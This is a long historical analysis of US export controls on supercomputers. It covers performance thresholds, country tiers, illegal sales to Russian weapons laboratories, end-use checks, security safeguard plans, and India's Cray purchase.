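Goodman's team had proposed in 1998 that each machine be rated by its largest possible configuration. This would have dealt with customers who bought small servers and upgraded them, but not with those who built clusters by buying many complete machines below the limit and linking them after delivery. New chips could also raise a computer's maximum performance after the sale.

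Livermore's analysts favored acknowledging what clusters could do, and one option was to raise the limit to match them. In January 2001 Clinton raised it to 85,000 MTOPS, based on defense officials' projection of the performance that clusters in Tier 3 countries would reach by the end of the year. Westin objected that these countries could now buy such machines almost a year before they could assemble equivalent clusters. The 1998 study had identified 194 militarily significant applications, and computers within the new limit could run all but four of them.

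A year's delay was a small loss if the forecast was right. The more important problem was that an integrated machine could do work for which a cluster with the same rating was badly suited. By matching the two ratings, the administration released those integrated machines.

Defense officials were considering the opposite approach, which was to leave clusters uncontrolled and restrict only the machines that clusters could not replace. The measure of memory speed that one of the department's programs was considering would have identified these machines, mainly specialized supercomputers from companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts told GAO that the market for these supercomputers was about 300 machines a year. The memory measure was the most promising idea for a threshold because it matched the known weaknesses of clusters and covered few enough machines for officials to track.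 The 2006 formula partly served the same purpose by giving extra weight to vector processors.

Other officials wanted to control software. Defense researchers were considering ways to encrypt military programs so that they would run only on authorized machines, or would destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Most of the experts GAO consulted thought there was little left to control. Secrecy rules already protected the most sensitive programs, and anyone could download the Linux operating system for free. The director of the Defense Department's computing modernization program partly disagreed, noting that several commercial programs would not run without a key the vendor supplied each year.

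In January 2001, Clinton made software the center of a broader proposal, which would have ended controls on computer exports to all but seven countries and strengthened protection of important military software. Westin pointed out that nobody had yet identified or developed the new software controls. Even effective controls would have protected only American software, and a laboratory that wrote its own code would have needed only the hardware.

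GAO also recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it would need if other countries gained military advantages from fast computers, including clusters of unlicensed ones. This was the only proposal that did not depend on keeping computers away from anyone. Commerce replied that the best countermeasure was to give American forces access to the latest technology, and Defense said that it continuously assessed foreign capabilities. Neither showed GAO that anyone had examined the threat from clusters. GAO later recorded that no action had been taken on the recommendation.

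### What the 2001 CSIS study advised

Commerce had also told GAO that it did not need a new panel of experts because the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was already studying the matter. CSIS had announced its commission in June 2000, and promised in *Technology Export Controls* (2000) that the members would be legislators, former national security officials, retired senior officers, industry leaders and policy experts. GAO replied that the commission's task was to design an international agreement, not to compare the costs and feasibility of the possible remedies.

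The commission published its report, *Computer Exports and National Security* by Owens, Schlesinger and Woolsey, on 8 June 2001. The report called for an end to Cold War export controls, stronger controls related to proliferation, and faster military use of information technology. *Study*, a Washington Technology article from that month, reported that the commission wanted to abolish all export controls on computer hardware because it did not consider powerful computers essential for building weapons.

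According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the commission considered MTOPS a static measure that could not account for clusters or for computers linked over the internet. The commission wrote that "Neither MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance."

The commission preferred to control military software. John Hamre, the president of CSIS and a former deputy secretary of defense, told Washington Technology, "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code." The commission also wanted the Defense Department to fund five "quick start" programs to bring commercial innovations into military use. Its general strategy was for the United States to "run faster" than its rivals instead of holding them back.

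Senators Fred Thompson and John Warner agreed that the armed forces should adopt new technology faster, but opposed ending the hardware controls. In a letter that CSIS printed with the report, they warned that ending them would give other countries "the means to catch up." Their objection does not refute the commission's claim that hardware controls no longer worked, but the commission's strategy did not strictly require abolishing them. The United States could invest in its own forces while making its rivals' computing slower and more expensive.

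The government followed only part of the advice. In January 2003 the Bush administration released most general-purpose microprocessors from control. Exporters still needed licenses to send the faster ones to countries the United States had designated as supporters of terrorism, or to military users in countries such as China and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the change to a revision of the Wassenaar list, so the commission may have had little to do with it. Congress kept the 1997 law's rules on computers.

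The panel of experts that met in 2004 had a narrower task than GAO had proposed. According to GAO, the panel was to replace the formula for rating computers. Officials adopted the panel's choice, adjusted peak performance. In doing so, they kept a performance threshold, which the commission had wanted to abolish, for integrated supercomputers and left ordinary clusters outside it.

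## Telling civilian buyers from military ones

Under the rules of January 1996, whether an American company needed a license to sell a computer to Russia or China could depend on the customer. The company could sell a 4,500-MTOPS server to a Moscow hospital without a license but needed one to sell the same server to a weapons laboratory. It had to decide for itself whether a buyer was civilian or military.

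### How the tiers worked

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) lists the six criteria officials used to sort countries into the four tiers: weapons programs and other threats, membership in nonproliferation agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history.

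| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, on grounds of speed alone |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa, Poland and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and those linked to weapons of mass destruction; above 7,000 for everyone else |
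| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with refusal the norm |

The speed limit depended on the customer only in Tier 3. In every tier, however, an exporter that knew a computer would help develop missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons needed a license, regardless of the computer's speed.

The change also made violations harder to prove. According to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, the computer chapter of the Cox report, a company had previously broken the rules if it shipped a supercomputer to any country except Japan without a license. Now the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, about the buyer's military or weapons work. The regulations defined knowledge to include awareness that such work was highly probable, which officials could infer if a company had deliberately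 avoided the facts.

The government reviewed far fewer sales in fiscal year 1997 than in 1995. GAO counted 395 approved licenses and one denial in 1995, compared with 42 approvals and six denials in 1997. Over the same period, exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330, and those to Tier 3 countries from 25 to 171. The figures partly support the administration, since officials refused only one of almost 400 applications in 1995. But they do not show how often companies decided against proposing a sale because they expected a refusal.

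A company could ask the Commerce Department to look into a doubtful buyer, but it had less help in recognizing one. *Rein In Technology Exports*, from Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, reports that experts wanted to warn companies about sensitive sites by name. The department refused, saying that American policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries. The department began publishing some names in February 1997, after the most damaging sales had taken place.

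### The Russian weapons laboratories

Silicon Graphics admitted in a guilty plea that it exported four Challenge L servers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory on two occasions in 1996, according to FreightWaves' *California Shipper Fined $1 Million for Illegal Computer Exports*. The laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, had developed most of Russia's nuclear warheads, and Silicon Graphics had not asked permission to sell to it. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that at virtually the same time, the White House was turning down IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which had applied for licenses to sell similar machines to the same laboratory.

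Washington learned of the sale because Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, boasted in early 1997 that his ministry had obtained the computers. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) reports his claim that they were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. The press put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, and a civilian customer could legally have bought computers of that speed without a license.

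Silicon Graphics said in 1997 that it had shipped the machines believing they were for environmental research. Its chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted to "serious judgmental errors" and said the company had been naive not to recognize its customer. The order came from the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, another name for Chelyabinsk-70. But Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department guide to Russian military facilities, written for exporters, listed the institute as a designer of nuclear weapons. The institute's own website also made this clear.

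The case took six years to resolve. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felonies on 6 January 2003 and agreed to a criminal fine of $1 million, according to *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a Commerce Department digest of violations. The company paid another $182,000 as a civil penalty, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on exports to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

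Miller (1998) reported in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that IBM's Moscow-based subsidiary sold 17 high-performance computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1996. The subsidiary told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. In court, it admitted that it had prior reason to believe the laboratory would use them to design, build or test nuclear weapons. It pleaded guilty to 17 counts on 31 July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per count. BIS's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) adds that the Commerce Department imposed a civil penalty of $171,000 and a two-year export ban, which it suspended. Russia declined to return the computers.

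Poor incentives seem to explain these sales better than the critics' conclusion that exporters could not judge their buyers. Silicon Graphics could have identified its customer from a government handbook, and IBM's staff in Moscow had reason to know what their customer did. Milhollin called the 1996 rules a "dishonor system" because they rewarded companies for not looking closely at their customers.

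### The computer in Changsha

A Sun Microsystems computer that reached a military institute in Changsha is better evidence that honest exporters could be fooled. Sun sold through a reseller in Hong Kong, which was in Tier 2, while the rest of China was in Tier 3. According to the House Select Committee, the reseller sold the machine on 26 December 1996 to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that specialized in parallel processing. Before delivery, someone resold it to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, which received it in March 1997.

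In June the reseller told Sun it had understood that the new owner was an educational institute in "Wuhan Province", under the Ministry of Education. Wuhan is a city in a different province from Changsha. Frank Deliberti, a Commerce enforcement official, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute and told Sun what he learned. Sun then tried to get the computer back.

China's trade ministry at first denied that the institute had any connection with the military. It later told the embassy that the Changsha institute did not exist and that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious. It said the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, and that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. Yuanwang reportedly belonged to the commission that ran China's defense industry. The computer returned to the United States in early November 1997. Commerce was still investigating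 when Cox's committee issued its report, which recorded no penalty.

If the ministry's second account was true, Sun was also at fault. But the paperwork listed a civilian buyer, the machine changed hands before it arrived, and a government ministry vouched for an incorrect account. A company could not have worked out what happened from its reseller's forms, and even the embassy needed several attempts.

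### What Cox's committee found

The House Select Committee found that companies exported 23 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China without needing a license in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and planned to export 434 in the first nine months of 1998. The committee added 23 machines licensed between 1994 and 1998 and concluded that China might have received 603 since 1996. Exports clearly grew rapidly, but this total is probably too high. The 434 were sales that companies had proposed to the Commerce Department, some of which may have fallen through, and some of the licenses may have dated from before 1996.

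The committee found that Chinese organizations working on missiles, submarines, aircraft and military communications had obtained American high-performance computers. It also judged that China had been using such computers for nuclear weapons work, but its evidence for this was thinner, and it acknowledged that little information existed on how China used the machines. About 77 percent of them were below 4,000 MTOPS. The committee thought computers between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS would help with two-dimensional models of a warhead, but could not say how much. Full three-dimensional models, which matter most to a country that has stopped testing, needed a million MTOPS or more.

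It also found that foreign scientists could use restricted computers without anyone exporting one, the problem that had worried William Schneider in 1985. By the late 1990s, American rules treated a foreign national's use of controlled technology inside the United States as an export, but Commerce officials could not recall the nuclear weapons laboratories ever applying for a license for such use. The laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and at one of them foreigners were using a machine well above the limit. The government therefore expected exporters to know more about their foreign customers than its own laboratories had established about the access they gave foreign visitors.

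### Ten days to object

Congress returned part of the decision to the government because of the Russian and Chinese cases. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, sponsored the provision, which became law in November 1997. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, threatened a veto over it, but the White House backed down.

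Exporters began giving advance notice of civilian sales to Tier 3 countries on 3 February 1998. Commerce passed each notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If none of them objected in writing within ten days, the company could ship the computer. Otherwise, it had to apply for a license.

GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) reports that companies had submitted 938 notices of proposed sales by 19 March 1999. The agencies had let 828 sales proceed, objected to 101 (about 11 percent) and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 license applications that followed, Commerce had approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action, usually because the exporter had withdrawn the application or had not supplied more information in time.

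A returned application blocked the sale, but not always permanently. Commerce had no system for tracking whether companies applied again and relied on its licensing officers' memories. Some exporters switched to a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license, so their customers still got American computers, but slower ones.

Nine of the objections concerned customers who had already received high-performance computers without a license. Five of the nine, four in China and one in Israel, involved possible links to military or weapons work, which suggests that the agencies knew things exporters did not. The other four, all in India, rested on the sanctions that followed the nuclear tests of May 1998, so the agencies had not necessarily learned anything new about those buyers.

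The review depended on the information in the agencies' files. According to a November 1998 Defense Department study summarized by the House Select Committee, officials assumed that a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A foreign buyer could also appoint an American agent to submit the notice, and an agent who didn't know the computer's real purpose could truthfully declare no knowledge of a military use. Ten days was too little time to check, according to the study.

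GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) estimated how many approved sales might involve sensitive users. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3 countries, nearly half for China. Of the total, 141 (3.4 percent) had required a license because of the user or the use. The Commerce Department called the estimate misleading because a license requirement did not prove that a buyer was military.

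The estimate has a more serious limitation in the other direction, because it includes only buyers whom an exporter or an agency had already identified as possibly sensitive. It therefore cannot show how many military buyers passed as civilians. The share was 70 percent for India, 2.5 percent for China and 0.6 percent for Russia. These differences probably reflect the sanctions on India and how closely officials looked, since it is hard to believe that Indian customers were over a hundred times as likely as Russian ones to have military connections.

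The notification requirement ended in March 2001. It had applied to computers whose performance fell between the military and civilian limits, and by then the administration had set the same limit for both groups. Exporters still had to watch for buyers developing weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise the speed of the computers they could sell without a license no longer depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian.

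### What a visit could establish

The 1997 law also required the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it was delivered to a Tier 3 country, whether or not the export was licensed. In the first year, companies reported exporting 390 of these computers. GAO found that officials had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent, all with favorable results. One unfinished check found two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user in violation of the rules.

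Of the 286 computers that nobody had checked, 187 were in China. Beijing had refused such visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it signed an agreement with the Commerce Department. The House Select Committee considered the terms useless:

- China could refuse any request.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American officials could attend only if invited.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived.

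The agreement did not cover computers exported before it took effect, or later exports that lacked a Chinese end-use certificate. The office that would issue the certificates reportedly had five staff. By November 1998 the two governments had completed one visit.

Elsewhere, American officials followed a checklist. They recorded the serial number and any sign of an upgrade, asked who could use the machine remotely, and noted whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks could show whether the computer was where it should be, which would have exposed the Changsha sale, but not what it was calculating. Energy Department scientists told GAO that an owner could easily hide the calculations, and that uncovering them would take experts, intrusive access to the machine's internal records and a lot of money. Each of the 104 favorable results therefore means only that an official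 saw the computer and noticed nothing wrong.

Commerce complained that the visits took enforcement officers away from investigations and would soon become impossible to carry out as more machines passed 2,000 MTOPS. Visiting every machine, however harmless its owner, was a poor use of a small staff. Fewer visits, limited to doubtful buyers, would probably have found more, although in China the department could not choose whom to visit.

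### Whether exporters could know their buyers

The two sides argued over these results at a hearing in October 1999, published as the House Committee on Armed Services' *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). Milhollin said notification had "performed brilliantly" and listed sales it had stopped. Digital Equipment had wanted to sell a $250,000 computer to the company that ran India's plutonium-producing reactors, and a $348,000 one to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which Milhollin said made components for China's long-range missiles. Silicon Graphics had proposed two sales, worth about $500,000 together, to Indian institutes linked to nuclear and rocket work. Milhollin argued that large companies should welcome a process that spared them embarrassment over such small sales. Notification required a form and a ten-day wait, and generated only three or four notices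 a day.

Dan Hoydysh, replying for the computer industry, said manufacturers had a bigger problem than the wait. They often sold to distributors, who resold to other distributors, so they could not name the final user when they shipped a machine. Some companies had lost sales, and others had removed capability from their products to get below the limit. Hoydysh was arguing for a higher limit, but his evidence about resale supports the critics of the 1996 system, because a manufacturer that cannot name the final user cannot tell whether that user is military.

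The companies' records had the same weakness. GAO found that one company reported a single reseller although it used several, and another listed the end use of some computers as "resale". Industry and government officials also told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian users from military ones in some countries, particularly China.

The administration defended itself by arguing that few machines had reached the wrong users. William Reinsch told Congress in late 1997 that companies had reported exporting 1,437 high-performance computers between January 1996 and March 1997. Only 91 had gone to Tier 3 countries, and the department had opened four investigations, two involving Russia and two involving China.

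These numbers came from the companies. They put Russia's total at 10 computers, but IBM's subsidiary alone later admitted selling 17 to Arzamas-16 in 1996, so the reports were incomplete unless some of the 17 were too slow to count. GAO later counted 28 high-performance computers exported to Russia by September 1997. If that count includes the 21 machines that IBM and Silicon Graphics sent to the two laboratories, three quarters of Russia's total went to nuclear weapons designers. The diversions were few compared with worldwide exports, but the civilian–military split had largely failed in Russia, the kind of country it was meant for.

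Reinsch also argued that no workable threshold would have stopped a determined laboratory. He said that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS, and that a limit low enough to matter would have covered the personal computers in a corner store. This is a reasonable argument against any control at those speeds, but it does not defend the administration's own rule. That rule required a license to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, which made sense only if refusing them was worthwhile. Chelyabinsk-70 also ordered machines of this class from three American companies, which suggests that the laboratories thought the extra speed mattered.

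### Institutions with two roles

Better information would have been enough to identify Chelyabinsk-70 as a military buyer, since its main business was nuclear weapons, but it would have helped less with the many buyers that were both civilian and military. In the first 13 months of notification, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 39 proposed sales to China, 29 of them to telecommunications organizations. According to GAO, the agency's officials said these organizations had close ties to the Chinese military and could use the computers to improve its command networks. The same equipment would also have carried ordinary telephone calls, so even an exporter with full information about such a customer might not have known whether the civilian or the military limit applied.

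Research institutes were also hard to classify as civilian or military. The Harbin Institute was a university and, according to Milhollin, also a missile supplier. He also cited a sale to Israel's Weizmann Institute, which he linked to that country's nuclear weapons program. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had bought a Silicon Graphics machine with about 32 processors. Johnston reports that its supercomputers were networked behind electronic firewalls, so outsiders could not easily tell which served civilian science and which served the military. A researcher could also use the same machine for climate models and missile simulations, perhaps from another building.

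Under the 1996 rules, an exporter had to classify a whole institution as either civilian or military. If the exporter called the Academy military, its astronomers and weather scientists faced the same lower limit as any weapons designers there, but if the exporter called it civilian, anyone with an account on the network could benefit from the higher limit. The classification had to be right on the day of sale, although the owner might keep the machine for years and take on new work.

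Commerce approved 16 licenses after the agencies had objected to the notices, without trying to settle what kind of institution each buyer was. All 16 carried the same conditions. The buyer could not pass the computer on without permission, the exporter had to confirm that it had been installed, and the buyer had to follow a security safeguard plan governing its use.

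## Watching how an exported supercomputer was used

A security safeguard plan is a promise by the buyer of a licensed supercomputer about who will use the machine, what they will run on it and how American officials may check. Such plans offered a way to deal with institutions with both civilian and military roles. If a plan worked, a university's climate scientists could use a fast computer while colleagues who designed missiles could not.

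### What the buyer promised

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard text, in a version written after the new performance formula of 2006. The buyer agrees to use the computer only for activities the bureau has approved. The plan forbids work on nuclear explosives, on missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and on plants for making chemical or biological weapons. It also forbids any national security work that the exporting country's government has not authorized, so a foreign army that bought a licensed American computer would need American permission to use it even for ordinary defense work unrelated to weapons of mass destruction.

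The buyer must keep the machine in a secure building and get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security to resell it, transfer it within the country, upgrade it or combine it with other equipment to raise its rating. The bureau's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the early 2000s, applied the same principle to new purchases. If a customer with a 69,000-MTOPS system wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to apply as if it were selling a 209,000-MTOPS machine. These rules addressed the problem of customers buying small servers and enlarging them later, but only for buyers who had needed a license, since owners of servers below the threshold had not signed any conditions.

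Security staff at the site supervise the computer from day to day. Their main tasks are these:

1. They decide whether each prospective user's work fits the approved uses, then supervise the opening of accounts and the issuing of passwords.
2. They arrange round-the-clock security monitoring, while software on the computer limits each person's use and records it.
3. They inspect programs as necessary and remove any that fall outside the license.
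4. They review the usage logs and keep them for at least two years.
5. They change passwords often and at unpredictable times, and refuse one to anyone who has broken the conditions.

The buyer must immediately report any suspected security breach to the exporter's representatives. It must also admit American inspectors on short notice. The inspectors may analyze any program run on the computer, compare current and archived logs with the approved uses, and check whether each user is acceptable.

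Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria may not use the computer or get physically near it without American permission. The plan separates physical access from "computational access", which it defines as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program". A system administrator has computational access, but a bank customer whose transaction passes through an approved program does not. The distinction makes sense because someone who can load a program can use the machine for almost anything. For purely commercial buyers, the nationality rule bans only computational access.

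The definition also covers people who use the computer remotely, and remote use became a problem again with cloud access to AI chips. A buyer needs the bureau's permission to give anyone remote computational access, and must then keep an audit trail of every user. The bureau's guidance required exporters to state in the license application where remote users were and what they would be able to do. If remote users could run programs they chose themselves, someone at each remote site might have to sign an addendum to the plan. A large company whose branches ran only set business or financial programs needed just one plan, signed at headquarters or by the system administrator.

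### Who needed a government's certificate

Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), the buyer signed the plan and its country's export control authorities certified it. By the early 2000s most buyers needed only to sign. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, about 90 percent of licenses for Tier 3 countries carried the standard plan. The bureau would most likely also ask for a government certificate if the buyer was a military organization or a university in a Tier 3 country, or if the computer was particularly fast.

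The buyer took the signed plan to the ministry, which certified it and gave it to an official at the American embassy. The exporter could explain the procedure and help the buyer find the right ministry, but it could not handle the document. This prevented an exporter eager for the sale from supplying the certificate itself.

In the 1996 wording of the certificate, the foreign government certified that the buyer "has declared" that it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and would follow the safeguards. The government did not vouch for this declaration, and promised only to tell the United States about evidence, such as a change of owner, that might affect the safeguards. This could help against a laboratory doing weapons work on its own. It was less useful if the government itself wanted the work done, although breaking a formal assurance to Washington could have diplomatic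 consequences.

### How strict the supervision was

The 1991 accord with Japan set different safeguards for different destinations. It simplified sales to Western allies, while countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would face what Fitzwater called "strict safeguards against misuse". Even with safeguards, the two governments might refuse some applications, depending on the country and the circumstances.

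The January 1996 rule abolished the separate regulations for supercomputers and listed 36 safeguard conditions that officials could choose from for each license. The strictest gave the manufacturer a continuing role in running the machine. The table compares the conditions with the later standard plan.

| Matter | Strictest conditions in the 1996 list | Standard plan after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Manufacturer's representatives on site, guiding the security staff | Security staff |
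| Usage logs | Staff check them daily and keep them for at least one year | Staff check them as far as necessary and keep them for at least two years |
| Programs | Staff and manufacturer certify each one before full-scale use | Staff inspect them as necessary |
| Operating system | Only the manufacturer's representatives may see or change the source code | Software must protect the system's integrity |
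| Outside checks | Quarterly audit by an approved consultant at the buyer's expense, and an official or company inspection at least once a year | Inspection on short notice, with no set frequency |
| Authorized remote access | Guarded terminals, dedicated lines and minimal computing time | Protection of the system and an audit trail of all users |

The most elaborate of the 1996 conditions divided the computer's work into two modes. In development mode, users could write and test programs after staff had verified that the purpose was acceptable. They could use the computer's full resources only in production mode, where they could not alter the program. Before a program could run in that mode, the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that it matched an approved use. The operating system recorded how each production job behaved so that the supervisors could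 build a statistical profile of the program.

At universities, a committee with an expert from each department might also have to examine every request for computing time, set limits for each project and report each month on any runs that exceeded them. Computers used only for banking, insurance, reservations, sales processing, mailing lists or stock control usually qualified for lighter conditions.

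The 1996 list could also require the exporter to do all the maintenance and keep few spare parts on site, which gave the manufacturer a means of enforcement. If the buyer broke the rules, the United States could stop the supply of parts. This was a serious threat to the owner of a Cray, but much less so to the owner of an ordinary server.

### India's Cray X-MP

Washington was reluctant to sell India a supercomputer because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union. India wanted the computer for a civilian purpose, forecasting the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours. By then, more than six of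 the ten days would have passed.

The United States and India were deadlocked over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had stopped insisting that Americans operate the computer or make surprise inspections. India had objected that such measures infringed its sovereignty. India could also threaten to buy elsewhere, and had shown interest in a Japanese model. In November, the United States and Japan had agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale, but Washington soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

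India asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, and the United States refused. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that India settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, in a $20 million sale, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington in October 1987. Until then, Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. A second agreement set guidelines for future computer exports to India.

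The Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987) records that in November 1987 Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told parliament that the two models contained exactly the same technology and identical processors. Singh was defending the purchase, but if his description was accurate, selling India the smaller model did little to ease the fear that Soviet engineers would study the technology, though it did halve the number of processors that anyone in India could divert to weapons work.

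The best date for the computer's installation is 25 March 1989. *Computing Infrastructure at NCMRWF*, a history by the buyer, the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting, says that the X-MP/14 arrived and that the center dedicated it to the nation on that date. India had signed the contract with Cray on 5 May 1988, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) put the purchase about 15 years before its publication, which is too early because Cray had not yet introduced the X-MP.

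In January 1997, Ahmed described the center's machine in *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* as an XMP-216 installed nearly a decade earlier. The date is roughly right, but the model number would normally mean two processors and a larger memory. Either Ahmed was mistaken or the center had eventually upgraded the computer and got the second processor that the US government had refused.

The United States supervised the center closely, whatever it had conceded in 1986. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, reported that the computer was under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Dasgupta, a former deputy director at India's space agency, recalled in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing* that a gatekeeper appointed by the United States strictly monitored who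 came in and what they ran. These accounts do not necessarily contradict the report of a concession, since a gatekeeper does not have to operate the computer and someone who is always present does not need to make surprise inspections.

*Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) cites Indian press reports from May 1992 that the Indian weather center turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use its Cray supercomputer. The engineers wanted to make "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian press complained of American highhandedness, while the Cray company pointed to the articles as proof that the safeguards worked.

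The incident is good evidence that supervisors could refuse an open request, even one connected to a national defense project. It is much weaker evidence about secret use, because these engineers announced what they wanted to calculate. It also shows that a rule for one machine could be stricter than American policy as a whole, since India's defense minister had told parliament in August 1988 that India was already working with the United States on the same light combat aircraft.

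### What supervision cost Indian science

Dasgupta's complaint concerned radar images. The space agency was developing an airborne radar and also received radar data from European satellites. Its own mainframe needed 8 hours to process a satellite scene and 12 to 18 hours to process an airborne one. The Cray might have been much faster, but the gatekeeper's presence ruled out using it. Dasgupta dates the episode to the period of sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests, but if American security at the center ended in 1994, it probably happened in the early 1990s.

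In this example, the ban hindered civilian research, but it was not arbitrary. The agency's rockets were closely related to missiles, and armed forces also process radar images. A reviewer who judged each program separately might have allowed the radar work. A ban on all space research was easier to enforce, but it also excluded harmless projects.

The dispute over a second Cray hurt both sides more. Auerbach reports that Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990. American officials then argued for two years about how to keep it from being used to design nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up in December 1992. By March 1993 the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test replacement parts for other machines. Its technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

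The 1991 accord came during this dispute and promised "strict safeguards" without settling which ones would be enough. The choice of buyer probably made agreement harder. The weather center had one main task, so a supervisor could learn what its programs normally looked like. A scientific institute has many departments running different programs, and this one was also a key site for missile research, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

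Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project welcomed the collapse of the sale. He argued that India's decision to build its own supercomputers vindicated the policy of making it hard for the country to buy a Cray. But the Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the institute in 1996. The institute had earlier waited two years for agreement on safeguards, but it could have received the Digital machine without a safeguard plan if the machine qualified under the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers.

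The rising threshold may also explain why direct supervision of the first Cray ended in 1994. The new definition of a supercomputer that February set the threshold well above the rating of the newer Cray that the F-22's designers had used, so the weather center's older machine probably no longer counted as one. If so, supervision ended because the machine had become ordinary by American standards, whether or not India's weapons designers still wanted to use it.

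### What logs and inspections can detect

The 1996 rule defined a usage log as a record of who used the computer, when, and for how much system time. A second log lists the approved projects and their purposes. Comparing the two can reveal an account that nobody authorized or a project that has used more time than its license allows. The logs cannot verify a project's stated purpose because the user supplies it, so an engineer could record a missile calculation as monsoon research and the entry would look normal.

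At five hours per forecast, one forecast a day would have taken about a fifth of the weather center's computer time. Researchers would normally fill much of the rest with experiments that varied from week to week, so an auditor could not treat an unusual job as a sign of misuse.

An expert inspector who reads the source code can often tell a banking system from a simulation of an explosion. Tasks that use the same mathematics are harder to tell apart. A program that calculates airflow can work for an airliner or a missile, and the two uses may differ only in the input file that describes the shape. The inspector would therefore need the data as well as the program.

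The 1996 rule let inspectors examine input and output data, but only if the files were on the computer during the visit or if staff had previously sampled and stored them. A user who deleted a program between samples would leave only a log entry. Certifying programs before full-scale use was a better defense, because a weapons designer would have had to get the program past the manufacturer's representatives or work only in development mode. It also burdened honest scientists, who constantly revise their programs and would have needed approval for each change to a certified one.

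In 2000, GAO collected opinions on a cheaper alternative, tagging and remote monitoring. The exporter would attach a device to the computer that observed it and reported to a command center in the United States. Officials from the Energy Department and its three weapons laboratories, along with industry representatives, saw several problems with the idea:

- It would not work without the user's cooperation.
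- Monitoring could not establish how the owner was using the computer or which applications it was running.
- An owner with unsupervised access to the device could tamper with it without the American government's knowledge.
- Watching many computers and sending the data home might take more resources than the government had.
- Privacy concerns might drive legitimate customers to foreign suppliers.

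A safeguard plan addresses the second problem in principle, since it lets inspectors read programs and data instead of inferring their purpose from a distance. But this is the costly, intrusive kind of check that Energy Department scientists had described to GAO. The plan gives the United States the right to inspect but does not supply the experts, and because it doesn't set how often inspections should happen, officials might never use that right.

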